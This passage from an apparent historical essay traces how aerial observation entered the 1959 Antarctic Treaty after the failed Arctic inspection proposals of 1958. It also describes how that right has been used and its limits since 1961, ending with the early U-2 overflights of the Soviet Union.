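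Dulles's telephone call supports Sobolev's charge about the vote, but it does not prove that the offer was empty, because the secret policy of May 1957 had already committed the American government to accepting this zone if Moscow agreed. The practical arrangements were much less advanced. Canada would have supplied much of the land in the zone, yet on 22 May, almost three weeks after the veto, the Canadian Embassy (1958) in Washington was still asking basic questions. It wanted to know what the United States meant by inspection on the ground and in the air, what bases and electronic equipment Canada might have to accommodate, and whether crews would have to notify an international body of flights in the Arctic.

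Lodge and Sobolev also sought different remedies. Radar posts and notice of flights could have helped the Soviet Union tell an exercise from an attack, and might have shown whether the bombers were turning back. That would have made a mistaken war less likely, but it would not have met Moscow's request for an end to the flights.

### The conference on surprise attack

On 31 July 1958 the United States asked for talks on methods of inspecting against surprise attack. Experts from ten governments, five from each side, met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of which preparations for an attack an observer could detect, and with what equipment. They treated aerial inspection as one of several methods to assess before governments made any political commitments.

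The Soviet side again offered aerial photography within 800 kilometres of the dividing line in Europe. It also offered photography of the Soviet Far East in exchange for photography of the western United States. It tied these offers to a one-third cut in foreign forces in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The Western experts had no authority to negotiate such measures. The two sides could not agree on an agenda and went home without a joint report.

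James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had earlier written to Dulles that surprise attack was not purely a technical or scientific problem, according to the list of documents in the US State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Experts could estimate how long a bomber squadron would take to prepare, but they could not decide whether Moscow should open its airfields before the Americans withdrew any troops, which was still in dispute, as it had been in 1955.

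### Why emptiness was not enough

In July 1960 the British MP Emrys Hughes asked the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, about making the Arctic a neutral area. Lloyd answered that the United States had offered in 1958 to make it an inspection area and the Soviet Union had refused (Hansard, 1960). Hughes then pointed to Lloyd's part in neutralising the Antarctic, where Moscow had by then accepted inspection.

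The emptiest part of the Arctic is the ocean, most of which was already open to inspection flights. *Polar Problems and International Law* treats the drifting ice as high seas, over which any state may fly. Inspectors needed consent for the surrounding land from the states that owned it, and their ownership was not in doubt. Much of this land was militarily important. On the Soviet side, the zone the United States proposed included most of the Kola Peninsula, where the Northern Fleet had bases, and Novaya Zemlya, a nuclear test site. Moscow's offer of April 1957 had left out both.

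The United States would have opened Alaska but none of the contiguous states. Most of the other Western territory in the zone belonged to Canada, Denmark and Norway, although it included the American air base at Thule in Greenland. The Soviet Union would therefore have exposed part of its fleet and a test site without gaining access to the bomber bases, factories and missile works in the western United States that the Soviet plan would have opened.

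The shortest routes between the two countries' heartlands also cross the Arctic. Bombers could use forward airfields there, and both sides depended on radar in the north for warning. The American military knew the region was sensitive, and had once held a polar combat exercise in the Antarctic to avoid a show of force in the north. Long-range missiles, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in August 1957, could take the same route from launch sites far to the south, so photographs of the Arctic would not have shown launch preparations.

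In the autumn of 1956 the United States proposed that both countries observe Arctic ice from the air for the International Geophysical Year, a coordinated research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. This proposal also failed, even though the flights were meant only to observe ice.

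## How aerial observation entered the Antarctic Treaty

The International Geophysical Year went better in the Antarctic than in the Arctic. Twelve governments took part in its Antarctic programme. The two superpowers had the largest contingents, with about 340 Americans and 175 Soviet citizens living there year-round in 1958, according to *Polar Problems and International Law*. Neither superpower claimed territory on the continent, but seven other governments did, and governments could not agree on who could inspect which areas until negotiators found a way around those claims.

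### The freezing of territorial claims

Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway all claim territory in Antarctica. As the National Academies explain, the other five original parties to the treaty (Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States) neither claim territory there nor recognise others' claims. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap on the peninsula south of Cape Horn. In the early 1950s an Argentine party there fired a machine gun over the heads of British explorers and forced them back to their ship. In 1953 the British tore down an Argentine and a Chilean hut beside their old airstrip on Deception Island. Warren Reynolds of the State Department described both incidents in a lecture (Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*).

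The dispute over who owned the Antarctic Peninsula extended to its airspace. If the peninsula belonged to Britain or Argentina, the other country's government aircraft needed the owner's permission to fly over it. If it belonged to nobody, no one needed permission.

The United States had held since 1924 that discovery without settlement gave no valid title. It recognised no claims and made none, but reserved its rights. In 1948 it proposed becoming an eighth claimant and sharing sovereignty with the other seven, most of which were unenthusiastic. Chile suggested instead that the governments set the question of claims aside for five to ten years and let one another travel and do research anywhere on the continent. American officials redrafted the Chilean plan many times before 1955 without reaching an agreement. Reynolds nevertheless saw it as an early form of the later settlement.

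In January 1958 the American government was still divided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to claim territory because they counted any Soviet gain in Antarctica as an American loss. One general proposed applying the Monroe Doctrine, which warned outside powers to keep out of the western hemisphere, but someone pointed out that much of Antarctica lies in the eastern hemisphere. Musto's *Cold Calculations* (2018), a history of the treaty's nuclear provisions, describes how Dulles overcame the chiefs' reluctance. Dulles sided with Paul Daniels, his adviser on Antarctica, who wanted a demilitarised continent under a treaty that included the Soviet Union. On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven governments to a conference.

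*The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), as published by the United Nations, deals with territorial claims in Article IV. A state that signs does not give up a claim or weaken its grounds for one, and it remains free to accept or reject other states' claims. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does in Antarctica can support or defeat a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

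Article IV made a general right of overflight possible by protecting each state's position on territorial claims. Australia could let Soviet aircraft fly over the sector it claims without conceding that its claim was invalid, and the Soviet Union could fly there without asking permission, which would have implied that it recognised the claim. The article also stopped states from using flights to strengthen their claims, for instance by photographing and naming a stretch of coast.

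### From the first draft to the October conference

The twelve governments began preparatory talks in Washington in June 1958 and continued them for fifteen months, while the conference lasted only about six weeks. Laverde (1990), in *The Development, Pursuit and Maintenance of a South African Antarctic Policy*, reconstructed the early meetings from South African archives. The Soviet delegation at first opposed discussing the substance of a treaty and wanted every interested state admitted. The American representative and those of four Commonwealth countries also met separately and went over most of their proposals before the other delegations saw them.

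Australia wrote the first full draft of the treaty, dated 10 July 1958, and all twelve delegations received it on 22 July. The draft would have demilitarised Antarctica, but it had no article on inspection. It left later meetings to decide by majority vote how to keep the continent peaceful, and one of their subjects would be the exchange of information and observers. It did include airspace in its definition of Antarctica, which covered the land, islands, waters and seabed south of 60 degrees south and the airspace above them.

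The United States submitted draft articles of its own on 11 November 1958, at the twenty-sixth informal meeting. One provided for observers to check that Antarctica was used only for peaceful purposes. It evidently limited their number, because on 28 April 1959 Daniels and Yuri Filippov of the Soviet embassy agreed that both governments might accept removing the limit. A low limit would have weakened the article considerably, because Antarctica covers about 5.5 million square miles, more than the United States and Western Europe combined, as TIME noted.

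On 11 May the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch to go through the remaining differences. Daniels recorded the conversation in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). The Soviet government had spent four years resisting inspection of its own territory, but when they reached inspection and Daniels mentioned the understanding with Filippov, Menshikov answered that he did not at that time foresee any major difficulties.

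The two men also discussed a provision in the American draft that allowed military personnel to work in Antarctica for peaceful scientific purposes. Daniels wanted to drop the word "scientific" so that military personnel could also carry out inspections, and Menshikov gave no sign of disagreeing. The signed treaty permits military personnel and equipment for research "or for any other peaceful purpose", so a state may use its air force for observation flights. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the Americans and the Soviets still disagreed only about which other states could join and how the parties would settle disputes.

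The United States insisted on a right of inspection. Washington feared that the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons in Antarctica, according to *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019). The U.S. delegation's instructions for the conference included the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which listed the conditions for signing as "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica", peaceful use, freedom of research and the freezing of claims. The department put explicit permission to use military personnel in a second group of aims, which it might give up if it had to.

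The conference opened on 15 October 1959 and spent much of its time on nuclear explosions. Argentina proposed banning all of them, while the United States wanted to keep the option of using them for science and engineering. The Soviet delegates objected that nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test. On 24 November the head of the American delegation, Herman Phleger, accepted a complete ban to get a treaty. The ban also made the observers' task simpler, because if they found evidence of a nuclear explosion, they would not have to work out its purpose.

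Inspection seems to have caused much less trouble than the nuclear question. In the index to the U.S. State Department's published documents, the entries for inspection and airspace each list one page from the period of the conference, while the nuclear question has more than twenty. The airspace entry also cites the preparatory talks, so the Australian definition had probably drawn comment before the conference met. The signed treaty does not use that definition. Article VI applies the treaty to the area south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves, and does not mention the air. By leaving out the air, the delegations avoided a statement about airspace that claimants and non-claimants would have read differently.

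When the twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, Article VII had a fourth paragraph on aerial observation. It is unclear who proposed it or when. The United States is the most likely author, because it drafted the inspection article and had been asking for observation flights since 1955. But Daniels's record of the May lunch mentions only observers, and the American position paper mentions inspection but not aircraft. The paragraph could have been in the American draft of November 1958, or a delegation could have added it as late as the conference.

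### What paragraph 4 allows

Paragraph 4 allows any consultative party to observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time. Consultative parties are the states entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings. The twelve original signatories have that status permanently. A state that joins later has it only while it conducts substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station or sending an expedition.

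The three paragraphs before it deal with inspection on the ground. The table compares the two rights by the six terms of an overflight agreement.

| Term | Ground inspection (paragraphs 1–3) | Aerial observation (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Observers whom a consultative party appoints from its own nationals | Any consultative party |
| Area | All areas, stations, installations and equipment, and ships and aircraft where they load or unload | Any or all areas |
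| Notice | Other consultative parties receive the observers' names, but no notice of a visit | None required; flights may take place at any time |
| Sensors | No rule | No rule |
| Results | Article IX sends observers' reports to all consultative parties | No rule |
| Refusal | No grounds | No grounds |

Under the Antarctic Treaty, countries inspect one another using their own national teams. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* contrasts these teams with the international ones that the agency sends to check nuclear materials.

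Paragraph 4 gives states the right to fly, whereas paragraphs 2 and 3 give designated observers the right of access on the ground. On a plain reading, an aircraft does not need a designated observer on board. A state may still want to carry one, because if the aircraft lands, only an observer has the right to enter a station.

An observer on board also gives the crew legal protection. Under Article VIII, observers and the staff accompanying them are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction for what they do on duty in Antarctica, and a pilot flying an observer would probably count as accompanying staff. If a pilot without an observer made a forced landing in a claimed sector, both the claimant and the pilot's own government might assert jurisdiction. The Australian draft would have reduced this problem, because it gave each state the exclusive right to punish its own nationals for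 offences against its laws anywhere in Antarctica. The final treaty kept exclusive jurisdiction only for observers, exchanged scientists and their staffs.

No state has to announce a flight or its route, but paragraph 5 of the same article requires each party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its occupied stations and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring in. An air force plane sent to observe would seem to be covered by this requirement. Other governments might therefore know that the plane was coming to Antarctica without knowing when it would fly or what its crew would observe.

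The treaty does not mention photography and sets no limit on cameras, ground resolution or altitude. Reading "observation" to mean only looking would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article VII, which is to ensure that parties comply with the treaty. A crew that suspected a violation would need a record of what it saw to convince other governments.

The treaty also does not specify who may see the photographs. Article IX requires parties to circulate the reports of designated observers, so a flight without such an observer apparently creates no duty to report. Article III requires parties to exchange scientific observations and make them freely available, as far as feasible. That rule would cover photographs taken to map a glacier but probably not photographs of another country's fuel store taken to check for military activity, though one flight could easily produce both.

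Aircraft could already fly over the open ocean south of 60 degrees south, and Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas. The new right in paragraph 4 therefore matters most over land and ice shelves, where a claimant might otherwise have objected. An aircraft's crew may observe a ship at sea, but observers may inspect the ship under paragraph 3 only where it loads or unloads in Antarctica.

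The consultative parties can fill these gaps by adopting measures to facilitate inspection, but every party entitled to take part in the meeting must approve them. Until then, Article IX lets each state use its rights under the treaty without such measures. A government that wanted to require advance notice of flights would therefore need the consent of the governments planning them. The Australian draft would have let a majority decide such questions.

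### The case for descent from Open Skies

Article VII(4) looks very much like the Open Skies proposal. Eisenhower offered unlimited aerial photography of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1955, and the Antarctic clause also has no quota and no closed areas. Both arrangements combine a declaration with a means of checking it. Under the 1955 proposal, the two countries would have exchanged blueprints. In Antarctica, each party reports its stations, expeditions and military equipment, and the others can check on the ground or from the air whether the list is complete. Eisenhower was president throughout this period, and Dulles was secretary of state until April 1959.

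The United States sent its invitations to the Antarctic conference on 2 May 1958, the day the Soviet Union vetoed the Arctic inspection zone, but the invitations were not a response to the veto. Daniels had begun work on Antarctica in September 1957, and the State Department had sounded out the other eleven governments on 24 March 1958, several weeks before the Arctic dispute reached the Security Council.

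The documents offer little support for a direct link between Open Skies and the Antarctic Treaty. The American position paper treats inspection as a way of enforcing the rules for Antarctica and does not mention Open Skies. Daniels did not mention it to Menshikov in May, although he might have avoided it out of tact. The treaty's preamble refers to the Geophysical Year and the Charter of the United Nations, but not to Open Skies. The use of "reconnaissance" in 1955 and "observation" in 1959 proves little, since negotiators had good reason to keep a military term out of a treaty demilitarising a continent.

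Paragraph 4 could also have come from ordinary Antarctic practice. Explorers had relied on aircraft there for decades. Richard Byrd, an American naval officer, flew to the South Pole in 1929. In 1947–48 an American expedition with two ships used helicopters to photograph long stretches of coast, and surveyed reference points on the ground so mapmakers could use the photographs. In 1959 there were about fifty scientific outposts, most of them on the coast and very far apart. Anyone who wanted to check such a continent for hidden bases would have thought of aircraft even without Eisenhower's proposal.

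Others also supported watching the polar regions from the air. In 1958 Leslie Munro, a New Zealand diplomat, argued for a permanent United Nations force. *Polar Problems and International Law* suggested that his proposal could reasonably extend to aerial patrols, and gave the Arctic and the Antarctic as examples of zones that the UN might administer before any emergency arose. These would have been international patrols under the United Nations, unlike the national flights that Article VII(4) permits.

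The claim that paragraph 4 derives from Open Skies is therefore an inference from shared authorship, timing and form. The inference is reasonable, because American officials who had argued for aerial inspection since 1955 can hardly have forgotten it when they negotiated the paragraph. This is enough to call Open Skies part of the paragraph's background, but not its source. The American draft of November 1958 and the conference minutes are the most likely places to find better evidence.

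### Antarctica as a precedent

According to Musto, the Eisenhower administration liked the fact that arms control in Antarctica seemed unlikely to influence wider disarmament negotiations, "either favorably or unfavorably", which suggests that it did not see the Antarctic clause as the achievement of Open Skies. It did not want to accept rules in Antarctica that it might have to oppose elsewhere. The nuclear provisions were the obvious worry, because the United States had rejected Soviet-bloc proposals for nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe and the Balkans. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces.

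Phleger gave Congress a very different account in 1960. He called the treaty a precedent in disarmament and in the law of space, and said it would "prove a valuable source of practical experience" with inspection. He also warned that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere.

The change came partly because Phleger was defending a treaty he had negotiated, and its value as a precedent was a good argument for ratifying it. The two views are also more compatible than they seem, because the United States had good reason to want other agreements to copy the Antarctic inspection rules and much less reason to want them to copy the nuclear ban. But Phleger was describing what the treaty might lead to, so his testimony is not evidence that paragraph 4 came from the 1955 proposal.

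Other signatories also saw the treaty as a possible model. Argentina's delegation spoke of precedents of historical significance in the nuclear field, and South Africa's hoped the treaty would help free the rest of the world from the threat of war. TIME reported that Howard Beale, Australia's ambassador in Washington, had suggested using it as a model for outer space. The Soviet embassy called the treaty "a good example for adopting similar decisions" in other regions. An American editorial in late 1959 proposed a similar arrangement for the Arctic.

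TIME itself was more cautious and pointed to the unusual conditions that had made agreement possible. Neither superpower claimed territory in Antarctica, there were no military bases to close, and very few people were there. Those conditions did not exist in the Arctic, let alone in Europe.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted inspection

The same conditions largely explain the Soviet decision. Khrushchev had objected in 1955 that flights would serve American intelligence, but this objection had little force in Antarctica, where an American crew could photograph every Soviet station without finding a bomber base or a missile factory. Moscow gave up almost nothing by accepting inspection there. That does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted the treaty, though, or why Menshikov seemed so relaxed about a principle his government had fought elsewhere.

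Better relations with Washington are an unlikely reason. When Menshikov made his remark in May 1959, the two governments were in a dispute over Berlin, and Khrushchev's visit to the United States was four months away.

Soviet leaders may have wanted to watch the Americans, who had about twice as many people in Antarctica and depended on their navy to supply them. In February 1955 a Soviet newspaper had suggested that the United States planned to test nuclear weapons there. According to *Cold Calculations*, British officials thought during the conference that the Soviets feared the Americans would disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion. If so, a right to fly over American stations at any time would have been useful. But the British were guessing, and they were trying to explain the Soviet position on nuclear explosions, not inspection.

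Propaganda may have been another motive. The embassy's statement presented the treaty as an example to the world, and Soviet diplomacy in Europe at the time favoured zones free of nuclear weapons. Moscow's later conduct suggests that it did not want other agreements to copy the treaty's inspection provisions. When the two governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Americans asked for unrestricted inspection on the Antarctic model. According to Musto, Soviet negotiators successfully argued that safety required visits to be reciprocal and approved in advance. For the seabed, however, the Soviet Union wanted the full demilitarisation it had accepted in Antarctica, and the United States resisted.

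The most persuasive explanation is that the treaty secured the Soviet Union's place in Antarctica. In 1958 all its stations stood in the sector claimed by Australia, and that August it announced plans for another in territory claimed by Norway. In 1948 the United States had proposed a settlement between itself and the claimants, which would have excluded the Soviet Union. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union could keep its stations, send its people anywhere on the continent and take part in decisions on equal terms with the claimants. It gave up only the chance to make a claim. Laverde takes the fifteen months of preparatory talks as a sign of how willing the Soviet Union was to take part.

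Menshikov gave Daniels no reason for his answer, so this explanation, like the others, rests on Soviet conduct and Western accounts. It fits the bargaining well. The United States regarded the Soviet signature as essential, which gave Moscow some leverage, and the Soviet delegation used that leverage on nuclear explosions and the admission of other states. But the United States would not sign without inspection. By refusing inspection, the Soviet Union would have given up a treaty that protected its position in Antarctica just to keep foreign aircraft away from a few research stations.

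## Aerial observation in Antarctica since 1961

Since the Antarctic Treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961, any consultative party has been able to fly over any station on the continent without asking permission. Governments have rarely used this right. They have inspected each other's stations dozens of times, but nearly always on the ground.

### The first inspections

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations of McMurdo and the South Pole, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024), which former State Department official William Muntean wrote for CSIS, a Washington research institute. Australia and Britain also inspected American stations in 1963, according to The Press' *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966), so the first three countries to use the right of inspection were all American allies.

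The Americans followed in January 1964. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on their trip lists two groups of observers, one that visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations and another that visited French, New Zealand and Soviet ones. It records no separate observation flights and no station checked only from the air, though observers who travelled by air would have seen some of the ground on the way.

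The United States wanted these visits to look routine. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the observers to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. The government published their findings, partly to show the Soviet Union that inspection did not have to be hostile. In December 1966 it named nine new observers, including a specialist in missile design and a parasitologist. American officials said at the time that inspections had found no irregularities and that they expected none.

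Aircraft became important to inspection as transport. Tucker Scully of the State Department led a five-person American team in 1980 and described the trip in *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica*. Coast Guard helicopters flew the team from an icebreaker to six stations on and around the Antarctic Peninsula in six days, and each inspection began when the helicopter landed.

### Two Australian flights

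The Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections* lists two clear cases of aerial observation by Australia, one in January 2010 and another in January 2011, both over Russian stations.

The first was over Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station in Antarctica, with many separate buildings and large fuel tanks. It stands on the coast about 800 kilometres west of Mawson, an Australian station. Nobody was there in January 2010 and the inland snow runway was unusable, so the observers stayed in their aircraft, a C-212 turboprop with a rear ramp. They stood harnessed on the open ramp while the pilot made several low, slow passes.

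Snow covered much of the site. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections*, the team could not reach a firm conclusion about whether the station complied with the treaty or about its environmental condition. The team gave Russia a full set of the photographs to help with planning, though the treaty did not require it.

A decade later Australian observers returned and landed, making the first ground inspection of Molodezhnaya since 1983. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* reports that they found clean-up and waste problems in the disused parts of the station. Snow had kept the 2010 team from judging such problems. But the visits were ten years apart, so comparing them can't establish exactly what the flight missed.

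The second flight, in 2011, was over Leningradskaya, which had stood empty since 1991. The station sits on a nunatak about 300 metres high, a rocky peak that rises through the ice. The same aircraft type made about 20 low passes in 50 minutes while the observers took photographs from the ramp. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland* praises the view but reports no finding about compliance.

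On the same trip the team landed at Vostok, an occupied Russian station deep inland, and watched the crew bring up an ice core from a depth of 3,684 metres. They also landed at Gondwana, a German summer station, but the buildings were locked and they saw only the outside. Landing at an empty, locked station may reveal little more than a good low flight over it would.

There have been at least two aerial observations, and other governments may have recorded flights of their own. The treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections of all kinds by early 2024, according to CSIS. The total for the United States is uncertain, because CSIS credits it with 17 inspections by then, whereas Muntean called its next one, in 2026, the sixteenth. In *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026), Tony Press, a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division,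 and the law professor Jeffrey McGee confirm that on-site visits far outnumber aerial observations.

### Why observers land

The most important evidence is usually indoors. The *Antarctic Inspection Checklists*, which the treaty parties drew up to guide observers, cover firearms, explosives and military equipment held at a station. A crew overhead might notice a gun emplacement, but not a crate in a storeroom. In 2020 Muntean's team inspected every part of three stations, run by South Korea, Italy and China. It found no weapons, explosives or military equipment, but there were military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations. The treaty allows military personnel for peaceful work, and an observer has to talk to them to learn what they are doing.

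Cost also favours landing. Australia's 2010 programme covered more than 12,000 kilometres to inspect five sites. Most of the expense lies in getting an aircraft, its fuel and its crew to the right part of the continent, so if the aircraft can land, the extra information is well worth the added cost. A ship can reach more sites than an aircraft where stations lie close together on the coast. In 2005 a joint British, Peruvian and Australian party used a Royal Navy icebreaker to visit 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

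Press and McGee argue that more aerial inspection would help governments that have few ships and aircraft in Antarctica. Their inspectors would not have to land, but they would still need an aircraft with the range to get there and back, and bad weather can prevent a flight as well as a visit. The argument is more persuasive for governments that already fly past remote stations on supply runs or could get a seat on someone else's plane.

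These limits have left large gaps in inspection. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists the facilities that nobody had inspected since the treaty's environmental protocol entered into force in 1998. They included Kunlun, a Chinese summer station that opened in 2009, and Mirny, a year-round Russian station last inspected in 1994. Many of the others were small summer camps, and Australia argued that inspectors should concentrate on larger sites. Governments also tend to inspect where they already operate. By 2024 Argentina and Chile had made all their inspections inside the areas they claim, and Britain had made six of its eight inside the area it claims.

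Distance and danger have also made inspections less of a surprise. The treaty doesn't require notice of a visit, but Muntean's team notified all three stations about 36 hours before it reached the first. He describes this as a customary courtesy that reduces disruption and the risk of an accident. An observation flight needs no help from the station below, so it could arrive with less warning, which would matter at least over an occupied station where there might be activity to observe.

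### The Navy's classified papers

The United States had insisted on an effective right to inspect everything in Antarctica. In October 1961, less than four months after the Antarctic Treaty entered into force, the US Navy asked how much a foreign observer could see.

Observers could board the ships that supplied American stations while the ships were loading or unloading. The Navy had already limited the coding equipment on these ships to items that a foreigner could see without lasting harm, but the ships still carried other classified papers. The USS Arneb reported that it would keep carrying such papers unless ordered otherwise.

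Owen, the State Department's special assistant for Antarctica, drafted an answer (Owen 1961, in *Inspection under Antarctic Treaty*). Under the draft, observers could examine a document only far enough to establish that it was a document. American personnel would stop them from reading anything marked secret or confidential, and ships and stations would keep as few such papers as possible. Owen asked the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for its views on the draft and called the case one of the first in the development of "inspection law".

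His distinction was reasonable, because the treaty gives observers freedom of access to places and equipment and does not mention reading files. But if an American captain could withhold his papers from a Soviet observer, a Soviet station chief could also withhold a logbook that explained what an antenna was for. Aerial observation avoids this dispute because nobody can read a file from an aircraft. That makes flights easier for a host to accept, but observers lose whatever evidence the files contain.

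### Satellite imagery and drones

Countries can photograph Antarctic stations by satellite without needing a right under the treaty. In the 2017 discussions, Australia suggested using satellite images to plan inspections. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an environmental group, proposed comparing images of a site over time, for instance with Google Earth. It also thought drones and body cameras could help observers if they were safe and did not interfere with work at the station.

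These ideas were meant to support a visit, and the group's final recommendations mentioned neither satellites nor drones. Norway stressed that what observers find on site matters most. Images taken over several years could still help inspectors choose which station to visit by showing a new building or a larger fuel store.

A drone is an aircraft, so on a plain reading of Article VII a consultative party could use one for aerial observation. An inspection team could launch it from a ship, or from beside a locked station like Gondwana, and photograph roofs and yards at close range. This would cost much less than sending a second plane. The treaty allows aerial observation at any time, but drone guidelines from Japan's Ministry of the Environment refer operators to the environmental protocol's procedures for assessing a flight's impact beforehand. In May 2026 Press and McGee were still recommending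 new airborne technology as a way to reach more stations.

### Dual-use equipment and recent disputes

The current argument is mostly about equipment with both civilian and military uses. A ground station that tracks satellites for research can also support a navigation system that guides weapons. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish research centre, describes rivalry with the United States in space as one of China's reasons for being in Antarctica, and Chinese research facilities there as important to that rivalry. Other countries have such equipment too. CSIS lists the American, Russian and European navigation systems beside the Chinese one, and recommends that Washington pay more attention to all satellite infrastructure on the continent.

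Observers in an aircraft can photograph a dish or a protective dome and record when it appeared, but not who receives the data. A landing team can identify the equipment and question the staff, but may still not learn where the signals go, especially if the station refuses to open its records. Some critics conclude that Antarctic inspection cannot detect disguised military activity. They are probably right about dual-use equipment, although the problem is partly a matter of definition, since even military equipment is legal there if its purpose is peaceful.

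Runways raise a similar difficulty. China plans to begin building a 4,000-metre runway on bare ice in the 2026–27 season, for aircraft as large as the Airbus A330, according to UA.News' *Australia revives Antarctic logistics agreement with China*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Observers flying over could measure the runway, but whether it served only science would depend on what the planes carried.

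Many governments also neglect the declarations that inspectors are supposed to check. CSIS found that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report for each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no government reported its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. If many buildings go undeclared through carelessness, a flight crew that spots one learns little about whether a government meant to hide it.

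In January 2026 American officials made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the coast of East Antarctica. It was the first American inspection since 2020. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) quotes a State Department release that listed checking compliance with the rules on military activity and mining among the inspection's aims. At the treaty meeting in Hiroshima that May, the parties welcomed the American report and urged one another to improve their own reporting (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Host Country Communiqué*, 2026).

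At the Hiroshima meeting, Russia reported that its ship Akademik Aleksandr Karpinsky had carried out seismic work in 2024–25 off the part of Antarctica that no state claims. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found that tracking signals had placed the ship in the Baltic throughout that season, and concluded that it had faked its position while looking for oil and gas. The environmental protocol bans prospecting, but Russia describes the work as scientific research.

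If the newspaper reported the position correctly, one flight over the right stretch of sea could have shown that the signal was false. Observers would still not have known whether the seismic work was for research or oil prospecting, because geologists and oil companies use the same methods.

### Does the right deter violations?

American inspections up to 1995 found no military activity, weapons or forbidden nuclear work, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Muntean's team found no breach of the rules on peaceful use in 2020 either. This record could mean that inspection deterred violations, or that no government wanted a base in a place so remote and expensive to supply.

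Flights that find nothing are especially weak evidence that no weapon is present. Suppose the initial suspicion is again 20 percent, but the weapon is indoors and each flight has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. By Bayes' rule, ten empty flights would lower the suspicion only to about 18 percent, whereas one ground visit with an even chance of finding the weapon would lower it to about 11 percent if it found nothing. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two methods would remain under any plausible numbers.

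Aerial observation can deter violations without frequent flights if governments believe that a flight is possible and would reveal a violation. That belief is reasonable for a large outdoor project, such as a missile site, though satellites now create much of the same risk of exposure. The right to observe from the air probably adds almost nothing to the right of entry when the object is in a shed.

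The best evidence that inspection rights change behaviour is that the American Navy reduced the secret material on its ships in 1961, before any inspections had taken place, because a foreign observer might come aboard. A weaker example is China, which submitted a final environmental evaluation for its new station in October 2021 after Muntean's team pressed it to in 2020, though it was already obliged to do so. Both cases concern observers on the ground. If Daily Maverick is right, the case of the Russian ship suggests that a crew that fears being seen may hide what it is doing instead of stopping. But the ship was also under American sanctions, which gave the crew another reason to conceal its movements, and Russia itself later reported the survey.

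Stronger evidence that the aerial right influences governments would have to come from their archives, such as a record of officials dropping a plan or moving it indoors because aircraft might pass over. Inspectors could also test what flights can detect by choosing stations at random, photographing them from the air and landing within a few days to see what the photographs had missed.

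## Observation without consent by spy planes and satellites

Although governments seldom used their right to fly over Antarctica, the United States flew over the Soviet Union without any such right. Between July 1956 and May 1960, its pilots made 24 secret flights deep into the country and took some of the photographs that Moscow had refused to allow. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed Soviet secrecy and refusals for the billions of dollars the United States spent gathering such information on its own, first with cameras on balloons, then with aircraft and satellites.

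### The U-2 over the Soviet Union

American military aircraft had been making short flights across the Soviet coast since the late 1940s, and from 1950 Soviet fighters attacked aircraft that came near the border. The U-2 could cross the Soviet interior at about 70,000 feet, higher than any Soviet fighter or missile could then reach. Eisenhower thought sending military pilots might look like an act of war. Air Force reservists therefore left the service and flew for the CIA, officially as test pilots for the manufacturer, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*.

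*The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of the programme, says Eisenhower made the Open Skies proposal to avoid the risks of secret flights. While the idea was still under consideration, he reportedly said "I'll give it one shot", and that if the Soviets refused, the United States would fly the U-2. The quotation comes from a later book. If it is accurate, he had planned for a refusal, but his reluctance to use the aircraft afterwards suggests that he would have preferred consent.

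Eisenhower approved the first flights in June 1956, for only ten days. The CIA had wrongly assured him that Soviet radar would hardly notice the aircraft, that no pilot would survive a crash, and that Moscow would find it hard to prove where the plane came from.

The first pilot reached Leningrad on 4 July, and the second flew past Moscow the next day. Soviet radar detected both aircraft, but not while they were over the two cities. Fighters tried to intercept them, and American analysts later found MiGs in the photographs, climbing towards the camera and falling away. On 10 July Moscow protested about a "twin-engine medium bomber" of the US Air Force. Washington replied, truthfully, that no American military plane had flown there.

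Eisenhower stopped the flights. He told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that if another country did this to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". A year earlier he had offered to let Soviet crews photograph the whole country, so he expected Americans to resent the lack of consent rather than the photography itself.

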